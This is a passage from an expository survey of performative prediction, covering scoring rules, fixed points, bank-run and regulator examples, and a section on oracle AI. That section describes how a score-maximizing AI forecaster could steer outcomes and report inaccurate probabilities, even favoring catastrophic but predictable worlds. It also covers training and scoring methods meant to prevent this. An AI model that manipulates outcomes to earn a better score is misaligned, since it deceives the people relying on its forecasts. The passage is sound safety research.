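Retraining makes the forecasts worse in this example. A forecaster who begins at 0 finds that the event happens 1% of the time, changes the forecast to 0.01, finds that the event now happens 2% of the time, and so on. After 50 corrections, the forecast reaches 0.5, then alternates between 0.5 and 0.51. Each of the first 49 corrections is the best response to the latest data but raises the error.

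Perdomo informally describes this predictor as passing all bounded tests, but the formal theorem covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. A bettor who buys at 0.5 and sells above it falls outside the theorem and would make a cent per ticket. In James's jump over the chasm, the chance of success always equals the forecast, so every forecast is calibrated and no bettor profits on average, even one who switches abruptly at a threshold.

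| Forecast | Squared error, Perdomo's example | Squared error, f(p) = p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.1925 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.1925 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

When f(p) = p, a forecast of 1/2 passes every possible test but has the highest performative risk of any forecast. It is also stable, because it makes the outcome a fair coin toss, for which 1/2 is the best forecast. A forecast of 1 passes the same tests with no error.

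The forecaster can become more accurate without changing how often the event happens. Suppose it tosses a coin for each person and forecasts 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The event still happens to half the people, as it would if everyone received a forecast of 1/2, but every forecast is now exactly right because the forecast determines the person's outcome. Both predictors are calibrated, but the one that tosses a coin has lower squared error.

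### Choosing forecasts for their effects

Accuracy may be the wrong goal when the purpose of a forecast is to improve the outcome. If a school correctly identifies students who are likely to drop out and then helps them graduate, its predictions will look wrong. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) therefore lets the loss function express the decision-maker's goal. If y = 1 is the good outcome, a loss of 1 − y penalizes bad outcomes regardless of the forecast's accuracy. When f(p) = p, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected squared error, but only a forecast of 1 minimizes this loss.

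Kim and Perdomo's method estimates the probability of the outcome for a person with features x under each item on a finite list of possible forecasts or decisions. Anyone with these estimates can find the best item for any loss by checking the whole list. Kim and Perdomo call the estimates a *performative omnipredictor* if, for every loss in a given collection, the resulting choices do nearly as well as the best of a given class of rival rules. They prove that if the losses and rival rules are simple, simple omnipredictors exist no matter how complicated people's reactions are. The amount of data their learning algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of losses and rival rules.

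The data have to come from an experiment that assigns forecasts or decisions to people at random. A school that always forecasts 1/2 never learns what a forecast of 1 would do, just as Garrabrant's program never learned that going left was better. To find out, the school would have to give some students discouraging forecasts at random. Stable predictors do not require such an experiment, but Farina and Perdomo leave open when stable predictors would also be optimal.

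A forecast chosen for its effects may also be false. Suppose the forecaster in the recession case can publish either 40% or 60%, and a recession is certain after 40% and impossible after 60%. An omnipredictor would contain both of these correct estimates. A forecaster who wants to prevent recessions would therefore publish 60% every month. No recession would happen, but a business that took the forecast literally would keep preparing for one.

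Choosing a predictor only for its accuracy can still steer outcomes. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) points out that minimizing performative risk amounts to getting people to behave in ways that make them easy to classify, which may not be good for them. In the school example, the predictor with the lowest squared error lowers the weaker students' chance of graduating from 25% to 23.3%.

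### Steering and informing

Philosophers have debated whether scientists should choose predictions for their effects, particularly in the case of COVID-19 models. Philippe van Basshuysen and co-authors argued that if alarming predictions led people to take precautions, this could count in a model's favor. They compared the modelers to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that using models this way imposes the scientists' values on the public under the guise of "following the science". Ortmann (2025) reviews the debate in *Performative Paternalism* and argues that influencing people through predictions need not involve deceit, and that unavoidable paternalism must be justifiable.

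Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, raise a different objection, which applies even if the forecaster has good values. Choosing a forecast for its consequences depends on a view about which consequences are good, so the forecast can't help settle a disagreement about that. They discuss an employment office that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. Some officials want to reserve training for people at moderate risk, because they think it would be wasted on those at high risk. Others want to help those at high risk first. If a predictor is built to serve one side's goal, its forecasts give the other side no reason to change its mind.

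Zezulka and Genin also reject the idea that a forecast is good enough if it proves accurate after people act on it. If the office denies training to people at high risk, they will stay unemployed and the forecasts will come true. In Swiss records, high-risk workers had been less likely to get into the most effective programs, even though they stood to benefit the most. Giving them priority could satisfy both groups of officials by narrowing the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising overall long-term unemployment, but forecasts of what will actually happen don't show this.

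Their alternative is to predict what would happen to each person with and without each program. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the same idea to a pandemic. Officials impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2, and distancing prevents them, so no single forecast is correct. But the forecaster can announce that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements remain correct whatever the officials do. In the recession case, the forecaster could similarly announce that the probability of recession is 100% if the government does nothing and 0% if it acts. Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictor can contain such estimates when the items on its list are decisions. A forecaster could publish these estimates and let readers apply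 their own values, instead of choosing a loss function for them.

Conditional forecasts work when the forecast affects the outcome through an identifiable action, such as distancing or training. If reading a higher number directly makes people more likely to succeed, the forecaster can condition only on the number itself. The forecaster could announce, "If we forecast p, the probability will be p," but this is true for every p and gives people no reason to expect one outcome over another. Any number the forecaster then publishes will influence people, and 1/2 is no more neutral than 1.

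The objection to steering is weaker here than in the recession case, because every available forecast is accurate. People who are told they will certainly succeed, and then do, have not been deceived. Choosing among accurate forecasts still requires a judgment about which outcome is best, and how much that judgment matters depends on the forecaster's influence. A traffic service with millions of users can move a traffic jam from one road to another, while a small competitor can do little more than predict it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this influence by *performative power*, the largest average change a firm could cause in people's data by changing its predictions. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much the firm can gain from steering.

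## Proper scoring rules and the forecaster who can cause a bank run

A traffic service that knows how drivers react can allow for the effects of its own forecasts. Someone who buys forecasts from an expert usually doesn't know the response function, and can only pay the expert according to how well each forecast matched the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study the case where the expert, human or AI, knows the response function and tries to maximize expected payment.

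### Paying for honest forecasts

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast p and an outcome y (1 or 0) into a score. Some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a probability of 70%, whatever anyone forecasts, and the score is 1 minus the distance between p and y. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.7.

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecast p when the event has probability q. A scoring rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so no forecast does better than the true probability. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The quadratic score, which is 1 minus the squared error, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers train language models by minimizing the negative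 of the logarithmic score.

Under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score depends on q. Under the quadratic score, it is 1 − q(1 − q), which is 1 when the outcome is certain and only 0.75 when it is a coin toss. For any fixed forecast, the expected score plotted against q is a straight line. The honest forecaster's expected score, written G(q), is the height of the highest of these lines at q. G is therefore *convex*, meaning that it bends upward, and it has no straight stretches because a different forecast scores highest at each q.

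The differences are harmless if the forecaster can't affect q. A meteorologist would earn more in a place with more predictable weather, but can't make the weather more predictable by changing a forecast. An expert whose forecasts affect q can gain by steering it toward values at which honest forecasts pay more.

### The best-paid forecast for the bank

In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, if a newspaper forecasts a run with probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The table gives the quadratic score for the three fixed points of f and two other forecasts.

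| Forecast | Probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

Among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well and 60% scores worst. No strictly proper rule could make 60% the best of the three, because a convex curve is never highest in the middle. But a forecast of 100% scores better than all three, even though it is not a fixed point. It overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 percentage points, but it also makes a run more likely, so the outcome is easier to predict. The newspaper therefore pays its expert most for announcing that the bank will certainly fail, although an accurate forecast of 10% was available. At the 100% forecast, a bettor who charges $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a run can't lose, and gains 5.4 cents per ticket on average.

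The tie between 10% and 90% arises because the quadratic score treats an event and its opposite alike. Treutlein and Hudson's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post that preceded the paper, shows that other strictly proper rules favor one outcome. One of them is equivalent to the quadratic score plus a bonus of one point whenever the event does not happen. If forecasts can't affect the outcome, they can't affect the bonus either, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected score. In the bank example, the bonus changes the best forecast to about 2%, and the probability of a run falls to about 8%. A rule with a bonus for the opposite outcome is also proper, but it would reward the expert for causing a run. The newspaper therefore has to decide which outcome it wants before choosing a rule.

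### A dishonest forecast with only one honest alternative

This problem can arise with only one fixed point. Suppose the response function is f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7), whose only fixed point is 70%.

| Forecast | Actual probability | Loss from inaccuracy, (p − f)² | Loss from unpredictability, f(1 − f) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.799 |
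| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.790 |

If the expert announces 85%, the best-scoring forecast, the event's probability is only 74.5%. Anyone who sells tickets on the event at 85 cents then gains 10.5 cents per ticket on average, and can repeat this for as long as the expert makes such forecasts. If the expert announces 70% instead, bettors have no expected profit. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, announcing the true probability both gets the best expected score and leaves bettors no expected profit. In this example, the expert can get the best expected score only by making a forecast that bettors can exploit.

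The trading analogy in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains why the expert goes beyond the fixed point. Under the quadratic score, raising a forecast by one percentage point has the same effect as buying 0.02 tickets on the event at the current forecast price. An expert who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% in effect buys 0.4 tickets. To go on to 85%, the expert buys another 0.3 tickets at an average price of 77.5 cents, but they will be worth only 74.5 cents each, a loss of 0.9 cents. The higher forecast also raises the value of the first 0.4 tickets from 70 to 74.5 cents each, a gain of 1.8 cents. The net gain is 0.9 cents, which equals the difference of 0.009 between the two scores.

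The expert stops when the loss on the next purchase cancels the gain on the tickets already held. For the quadratic score, this happens when

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. In the example, both sides equal 0.105. The left side is the forecast's inaccuracy and also the average profit of someone who sells a ticket at that price. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast would have no effect on the outcome, or if the forecast is exactly 1/2.

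Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every smooth, strictly proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is honest only by a similar coincidence. If a random process generates smooth response functions without favoring particular values or slopes, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast. They also prove that, for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function with a slope below 1 that has only that fixed point, but for which a different forecast scores better.

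The proof of the second result starts from f(p) = p, where every forecast is honest and some extreme forecast scores higher than the chosen fixed point. It then moves every probability slightly toward that point, which removes the other fixed points but changes the scores very little. With f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, for example, the only fixed point is 50%, which has a quadratic score of 0.75, but a forecast of 100% produces a probability of 95% and scores 0.95.

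A reader of the post suggested that the same trade-off might explain why people are often overconfident. If confidence improves someone's chances, the most rewarding level of confidence is higher than the chance of success it produces, as 85% is higher than 74.5%. This explanation would need separate evidence about how people form their beliefs, since the theorem assumes an expert who deliberately maximizes a score.

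### Limits on the error

The expert's error can be large only if the forecast has a large effect. If f is never steeper than L, the error of the best quadratic forecast is at most L/2. If L is also below 1, the forecast's distance from the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L. Oesterheld and colleagues found that both limits can be reached for slopes up to 1/2. For instance, if f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, the best forecast is 100%, which gives the event a probability of 80%, and the fixed point is about 67%. The error is 20 points and the distance is about 33 points, the largest values possible when L is 0.4.

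For steeper response functions, the error can be small even when the forecast is far from the fixed point. Suppose f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80%, and f(p) stays at 80% for higher ones. The only fixed point is 80%, with a score of 0.84. A forecast of 0 gives the event a probability of 2.4% and scores 0.976. A bettor could make only 2.4 cents per ticket by betting against this forecast, even though the forecast has made a likely event very unlikely. The bettor's profit measures the forecast's error, not its effect on the event. So even if the only fixed point is safe, an expert who maximizes the score may bring about a very different outcome.

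### Scoring rules that reduce the error

Other scoring rules change the balance between accuracy and steering. For two outcomes, the error of the best forecast p, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where G′ is the slope of the honest-score curve and G″ is its curvature. The slope represents the reward for moving the outcome to a better-paid probability, and the curvature represents the penalty for misreporting. With the logarithmic score, the best forecast in the example with a fixed point of 70% is about 79.5%, and the event's probability is about 72.8%. This reduces the error from 10.5 points to less than seven. The logarithmic score also prevents false claims of certainty, since it imposes an infinite penalty when something happens that the forecaster called impossible.

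Oesterheld and colleagues make the error arbitrarily small by using an exponential rule, in which G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp) for some large number K. The ratio of slope to curvature is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. If K is 30, the best forecast in the same example is 71.4% and the actual probability is 70.4%, an error of one percentage point.

The drawback of the exponential rule is that the stakes vary enormously. The penalty for overstating a probability by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kq). With K = 30, it is about 150 times as large when the true probability q is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, and about 26 billion times as large at 90% as at 10%. An AI system trained with this rule might learn very little about events with low probabilities. A human expert might receive millions of dollars for accuracy in one case and a few cents in another. Oesterheld and colleagues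 prove that, for every rule with such a strong guarantee and a given L, the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The exponential rule also gives the expert a reason to prefer one fixed point over another. Its honest score rises with p, so the expert prefers the bank's fixed point at 90%. Under a mirror-image rule, whose honest score falls as p rises, the expert prefers 10%. The newspaper can nearly eliminate dishonest forecasts with either rule, but its choice between them still affects whether the bank survives.

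### Three outcomes

No scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three possible outcomes, such as a bank staying open, merging with another bank or failing. We can picture a forecast as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each outcome, and the honest score as the height of a bowl-shaped surface above that point. Contour lines connect forecasts with the same honest score.

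A report's expected score is the height of the plane that touches the surface at that report, measured above the point representing the *actual* probabilities. This plane is level along the contour line and rises in the uphill direction. An expert therefore loses almost nothing if the actual probabilities lie to one side of the report, and gains if they lie uphill. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which moving the report sideways pushes the actual probabilities uphill, so the best report is inaccurate. With only two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line and have no sideways direction, so a designer can penalize every error by making the curve bend sharply enough.

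The theorem rules out perfect honesty but not close approximations to it. When L is small, the proof shows only that an error of about 0.013 × L is unavoidable. The true minimum error may be larger, since the proof doesn't identify the worst case.

To see how large the errors are in less carefully chosen cases, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the quadratic score. For each simulated world, they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome the expert might call certain. A less confident forecast produced the average of the five, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They generated 1,000 worlds and stopped the calculation in 52 because it took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

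| Distance of the best-scoring forecast from | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| the actual probabilities | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.092 |

These are Euclidean distances, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. In these worlds, the general limit on the error was far above the actual error, by 0.40 on average. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability. The correlation with error was slightly higher for this distance (0.41) than for the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31).

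The simulations show that large errors don't require a specially designed response function. In the simulated worlds, a forecaster who switches from calling one outcome certain to calling another replaces the whole probability distribution with an unrelated one. Few real forecasters have this much influence, so the simulations are weaker evidence of how often such errors would occur in practice.

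### Training that ends at a fixed point

An expert need not maximize the score this way. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) describes a game between two players. One chooses a forecast to match a stated belief, and the other sets the belief to the probability that the forecast produces. If they choose simultaneously, the only equilibria are fixed points, because at any other forecast one player would want to change. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the other player's response, it chooses the forecast with the highest score, which is 85% in the example above.

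Some training methods resemble the simultaneous game. Training by *gradient* methods repeatedly changes a forecast by a small step in the direction that improves the score. For the quadratic score, the slope of the expected score is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards steering the outcome. A *stop-gradient* is a programming instruction that treats a quantity as constant when calculating a training step. Applying it to the outcome's probability removes the second term. In the example, the first term is zero at a forecast of 70%, so training with a stop-gradient ends there. The second term is 0.12 at that forecast, so training with the full slope continues until the two terms cancel at 85%.

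Ordinary training on observed outcomes has the same effect as a stop-gradient. After each forecast, the forecaster sees whether the event happened and moves p slightly toward 1 or 0. The average step is proportional to f(p) − p, so training doesn't reward the forecaster for steering the outcome. Small steps can also succeed where full retraining fails. On the steep ramp from 0.49 to 0.51 that replaced Dawid's jump, suppose a forecaster starts at 0.501 and always announces the probability that its last forecast produced. It moves to 0.45, then to 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1. If it instead moves only 1% of the way toward that probability each time, it roughly halves its distance from 0.5 with each step.

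*No-regret learning* also leads to accurate forecasts if regret is defined with the outcomes held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with a rival who knows the probability that each forecast produces, but not the outcome. Under the quadratic score, the rival's expected advantage in each round is (p − f(p))². They prove that if the response function is continuous, the average regret tends to zero exactly when the average error does. The forecasts may still keep moving between different fixed points. If each rival is instead scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused, the forecaster can avoid regret only by steering the outcomes.

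Small changes in training can bring steering back. A developer might have the system try many forecasts, record the average score of each and use the one with the highest average, which in the example is 85%. Even if each system trains with a stop-gradient, a developer who tests several training methods and keeps the one with the highest total score may select a method that steers.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer methods that lead to fixed points, because these methods give decision-makers accurate information and don't select a fixed point to serve a goal. But they don't avoid harmful fixed points either. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 59% and keeps announcing the latest probability drifts down to 10%, while one who starts at 61% drifts up to 90%. Neither forecaster prefers one outcome to the other, but the second still makes the bank likely to fail. The result depends on the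 first forecast, which might come from data about other banks whose customers never saw a forecast.

### AI systems that answer questions

Much of this research concerns *oracle AI*, a proposed type of AI system that only answers questions. Its supporters hope that it would be safer than a system that pursues goals. But an oracle that maximizes a score has the same reason to steer outcomes as the newspaper's expert. Hudson (2025) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that, in the worst case, it might prefer a world without living people, because dead people are easier to predict. A single yes-or-no forecast will rarely have much influence, but a system that answers many questions may.

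Ordinary gradient training doesn't reward steering, but Hudson lists several ways a system might still come to do it. A system might search for the answer with the highest expected score. Competition between companies, or between versions of a system, might favor systems that steer. A system trained only on historical data might also behave differently once its answers can affect events.

Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" describes a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask about. It prompted a debate about whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that it wouldn't by default. Its model of the world might include a prediction machine, but it wouldn't identify that machine as itself, and its answer wouldn't be available to it before it had computed it. Lukas Finnveden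 replied that if the machine's answers affect its later training data, training will favor versions whose answers come true. Maxwell had in mind a machine that only fits recorded situations and outcomes, so they disagreed partly about how the training would work.

Demski's own reply was that prophecies can develop even if the machine never searches for them. Suppose someone often asks the machine to predict what they will do, and tends to follow the prediction when they understand how. Their behavior becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions reinforce it. Predictions that work well as suggestions come true most often, so the machine learns to give them more often. Together, the person and the machine reach a fixed point without either searching for one. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may predict the final pattern from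 the start.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 proposal for *counterfactual oracles* would avoid the problem by asking about a world that the answer cannot influence. The newspaper could ask how likely a run would be if nobody read the forecast. To reward accuracy, it could withhold some answers at random and score only those. The system then gains nothing from influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers it is scored on. But the forecast may be wrong once people read it, like the private forecast of 60% in the election example.

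Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, as in the pandemic example. In Hudson's hospital example, patients get extra care if their predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is accurate, and a forecast of exactly 70% gets the best quadratic score, but the patient then goes without the extra care. Separate forecasts of 90% and 20% would be accurate and useful, but an expert paid for accuracy still has a reason to lie. Whether a patient will die is easier to predict when the risk is 90% than when it is 20%, so the expert does best by claiming that the risk *with* extra care is above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care and never finds out that this claim was false.

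Earlier solutions required the decision-maker to choose every action, including bad ones, with some probability, or to pay the expert in proportion to how good the outcome was. A hospital can't deny care at random, and it may be hard to put a value on every outcome. Hudson instead uses two or more experts and scores each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An expert then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps all the experts equally.

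Suppose one expert falsely forecasts a 95% risk of death if the hospital provides extra care, while a second gives the correct figure of 20%. The hospital uses the more favorable forecast for each action and picks the action that looks best, so it provides the care. The first expert's expected squared error is 0.7225 and the second's is 0.16, so the first loses 0.5625 to the second on average. If an expert instead makes a bad action look too good, the hospital takes that action and an honest rival wins in the same way. Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium of this game, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can guarantee this. In experiments with a simple simulated environment, training with this score also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

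The main theorem assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. It also doesn't guarantee completely honest forecasts about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, although a bad enough lie about one lets a rival profit. The method needs a decision-maker who can choose between the actions that affect the outcome, so a hospital could use it to choose treatments, but a newspaper couldn't use it to forecast a bank run, because its readers decide for themselves whether to withdraw their savings.

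## Market prices that trigger the event they predict

Anyone who notices a wrong price in a financial market can profit from it, so traders don't need a scoring rule to reward accuracy. Economists say a price is in *rational expectations equilibrium* when it equals the asset's expected value given everything traders know, including how other people will respond to the price. If an asset's value depends on its own price, an equilibrium is a fixed point of prices rather than probabilities.

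Suppose a share in a troubled bank is worth $90 if the regulator rescues the bank and $60 if it doesn't. The regulator rescues the bank exactly when the share price is below $80. A buyer at $70 gains $20 because the regulator rescues the bank, and a seller at $80 gains $20 because it doesn't. The share is worth $90 at any price below $80 and $60 at any other price, so this jump, like Dawid's, means that no price equals the share's value.

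A gradual response restores the equilibrium. If the chance of a rescue falls evenly from 1 at a price of $70 to 0 at $80, the expected value of the share at a price P in this range is

60 + 30 × (80 − P)/10 = 300 − 3P.

This equals P only at $75, where the regulator rescues the bank half the time. If the range narrows toward $80, the equilibrium price approaches $80 and the chance of a rescue approaches 2/3, because 60 + 30 × 2/3 = 80.

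The sharp trigger rules out an equilibrium only for banks whose shares are worth at least $50 but less than $80 without a rescue. A bank worth less than $50 without a rescue is worth less than $80 even with one, so its price stays below the trigger and the rescue goes ahead. A bank worth $80 or more without a rescue trades at that value.

### What a regulator can learn from a price

Regulators look at market prices because traders may know things about a bank that its supervisors don't. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, study a regulator who wants to help weak banks but has to infer from the price which ones are weak. For example, if the regulator wants to rescue every bank whose shares would be worth less than $80 without a rescue, a price of $100 could mean either that the shares would be worth $70 without a rescue and traders expect one, or that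 they would be worth $100 and traders expect no rescue. A company's board has the same problem when a moderate share price could mean either that the chief executive is adequate or that traders expect the board to replace a bad one.

If the regulator knows only the price, no equilibrium exists. If two banks of different quality had the same price, the regulator would rescue both with the same probability, so their shares would have different values and the price would be wrong for at least one. If every quality of bank had its own price, the regulator could identify the weak banks and rescue exactly those, but then the banks worth $70 and $100 would have the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money at any price.

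They also cite evidence that expected help affects actual market prices. A 2001 study by DeYoung and co-authors found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after examiners gave those banks unexpectedly poor ratings, presumably because investors expected the regulator to act.

The regulator can solve the problem with a good enough estimate of its own. Suppose its estimate of a bank's value without a rescue is always off by less than $15. When the price is $100, the two possible values are $30 apart, so the estimate rules one out, and the regulator can rescue exactly the banks it wants to. If the estimate can be off by more than $15, half the effect of a rescue, there is again no equilibrium. If the largest possible error is only just under $15, there may also be equilibria in which the regulator intervenes too often if it watches share prices, or too rarely if it watches certain kinds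 of debt. Watching both shares and debt, or publishing the estimate, removes these extra equilibria. Neither helps if the estimate is too inaccurate, so market prices can't fully replace a regulator's own inspections.

A second market can resolve the ambiguity in the share price. Suppose traders can also buy a ticket that pays $1 if the regulator rescues the bank. If the share costs $100, the bank is worth $70 without a rescue when the ticket costs $1, and $100 when the ticket costs nothing. Bond and colleagues prove that with such a market the only equilibrium is the one the regulator prefers, however poor the regulator's information. The ticket works only if everyone can verify the intervention. Futures on the US central bank's interest rate already provide a market of this kind for monetary policy.

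The regulator could instead commit to a rule based only on the price, such as the gradual rule above. An equilibrium then exists, but the regulator must sometimes act against its own preference. Under the gradual rule, a bank worth v dollars without a rescue, where v is between 40 and 80, trades at (v + 240)/4 and has a (80 − v)/40 chance of a rescue. The regulator can infer each bank's condition from its price and would like to rescue all these banks, but it rescues the one worth $60 only half the time. A steeper rule would affect fewer banks, but Bond and colleagues prove that the range of values at which the regulator departs from its preferred policy is always at least as wide as the effect of a rescue at the threshold, here $30. *Market-Based Mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Stookey and Poggi, 2021) characterizes more generally which combinations of market outcomes and actions a decision-maker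 can bring about in equilibrium, including when manipulation is a concern.

### Central banks and private forecasts

A central bank that relies on private inflation forecasts faces a similar problem. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that setting policy so that these forecasts always equal the bank's target is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium. If policy kept the forecast at 2% whatever happened to the economy, the forecast would contain no information about what the bank needed to do.

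Suppose a shock will raise inflation from 2% to 3% unless the bank responds. Forecasters know about the shock, but the bank sees only their forecast. If the bank lowers inflation by 4 points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 2%, the forecast settles at 2.2%, since 3 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.2. If it lowers inflation by 99 points instead, the forecast settles at 2.01%. No finite response brings the forecast to exactly 2%, and a strong response magnifies mistakes in reading the forecast. With the 99-point rule, misreading it by a tenth of a point would move inflation by almost 10 points.

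Such mistakes are likely if the forecast comes from asset prices. Bernanke (2004) pointed out in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* that the inflation rate implied by bond prices includes compensation for risk. Estimates of this compensation generally ranged from 0.35 to 1 percentage point, and it seemed to vary over time.

Bernanke and Woodford also found that economies with less strict forecast-based rules are particularly likely to have many equilibria. In the extreme case, a central bank delivers whatever inflation the market expects, so every forecast comes true. Bernanke warned in the 2004 speech that trying to meet the market's expectations of policy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors".

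Bernanke and Woodford concluded that the bank needs its own explicit model of the economy, much as the regulator needs its own estimate. They also wrote, in a passage that Woolsey (2011) quotes in a blog post, that a bank can keep private forecasts on target without following a rule that reacts to those forecasts. If the bank in the example could detect the shock itself, it would lower inflation by one point, and forecasters who expected this would forecast 2%.

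### Price triggers in the laboratory

After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists proposed that banks issue *contingent capital*, bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Some wanted the bank's share price to trigger the conversion. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, showed that such a trigger leads to a unique equilibrium only if traders expect the conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders. But without such a transfer, the conversion can't punish bank managers for taking excessive risks.

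Banks' early contingent bonds used accounting measures as triggers, so there was no market evidence about price triggers. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested price triggers on 424 students in 34 laboratory sessions. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset with a basic value between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. To create a reason to trade, the experimenters made the asset worth 60 cents less to four of the traders, and nobody knew which group they were in.

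In the simplest version, a conversion happened automatically if the median price was below $5. In some rounds the conversion added $2 to the asset's value, so no equilibrium exists for basic values from $3 to just under $5. In others it subtracted $2, which creates two equilibria for basic values from $5 to just under $7. For example, an asset with a basic value of $5.50 could trade at $5.50 without a conversion or at $3.50 with one, and either price would match the asset's value.

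In another version, students acting as regulators saw the median price and decided whether to convert. They earned $10 for a correct decision, which meant converting if the basic value was below $5 and not converting otherwise. The table shows how often the wrong decision occurred near that threshold.

| Effect of conversion | Basic value | Errors with automatic trigger | Errors with regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
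| Adds $2 | $4.40–$4.99 | 58% | 34% |
| Adds $2 | $5.00–$5.59 | 8% | 50% |
| Subtracts $2 | $5.00–$5.59 | 67% | 45% |

Prices also became much less accurate. In rounds without conversions, the median price was on average 14 to 28 cents away from the basic value. With an automatic conversion that added $2, prices for basic values just below $5 were on average about $1.62 away from the value after conversion, almost always below it, so they were only about 38 cents above the basic value. Yet conversions happened in 42% of these rounds, adding 84 cents on average. A trader to whom the asset was worth its full basic value could have gained roughly 46 cents on average by buying at the median price and holding.

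The regulators did badly even where theory predicted a unique equilibrium. When a conversion subtracts $2, prices between $3 and $5 should never occur, because weak banks trade below that range and sound banks trade above it. They did occur, and many regulators apparently treated them as a simple signal to convert.

In a third version, traders could also buy tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted. Bond and colleagues' theorem implies that these tickets should have removed the confusion. When conversion added $2, the tickets reduced the average price error by more than 70 cents for basic values from $3 to just under $5. But regulators made as many mistakes as before for values from $5.00 to $5.59, where the average ticket price was 52 cents. Tickets cost at least 77 cents on average for lower values and at most 14 cents for higher ones, so they were informative except where regulators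 most needed help. The theorem describes an equilibrium but not how traders find it. Finding it was also harder in the experiment than in the theory, because some traders couldn't tell at first which side of $5 the basic value was on.

In a follow-up experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) found that a regulator made fewer errors than an automatic trigger when conversion lowered the share's value, particularly if the regulator had independent information. The automatic trigger did better when conversion raised that value.

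### Many small traders and one large one

When the event's probability responds smoothly to the market forecast, each trader's share of the capital also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a simplified prediction market in which each trader submits a forecast that is scored with a strictly proper scoring rule. The market forecast is the average of these forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and the event's probability depends on this average.

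If a trader holds a share w of the capital, changing their forecast by one point moves the market forecast by only w points. Their reward for steering the outcome shrinks in the same proportion, but the penalty for an inaccurate forecast does not. With the quadratic score, a trader's forecast in a Nash equilibrium is within wL/2 of the actual probability, where L is the steepest slope of the response function. So if every trader's share is small enough, the individual forecasts and the market forecast are all close to a fixed point.

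A single expert did best by announcing 85% when the response function was f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7). The same function shows how quickly the error falls as the number of equally large traders grows.

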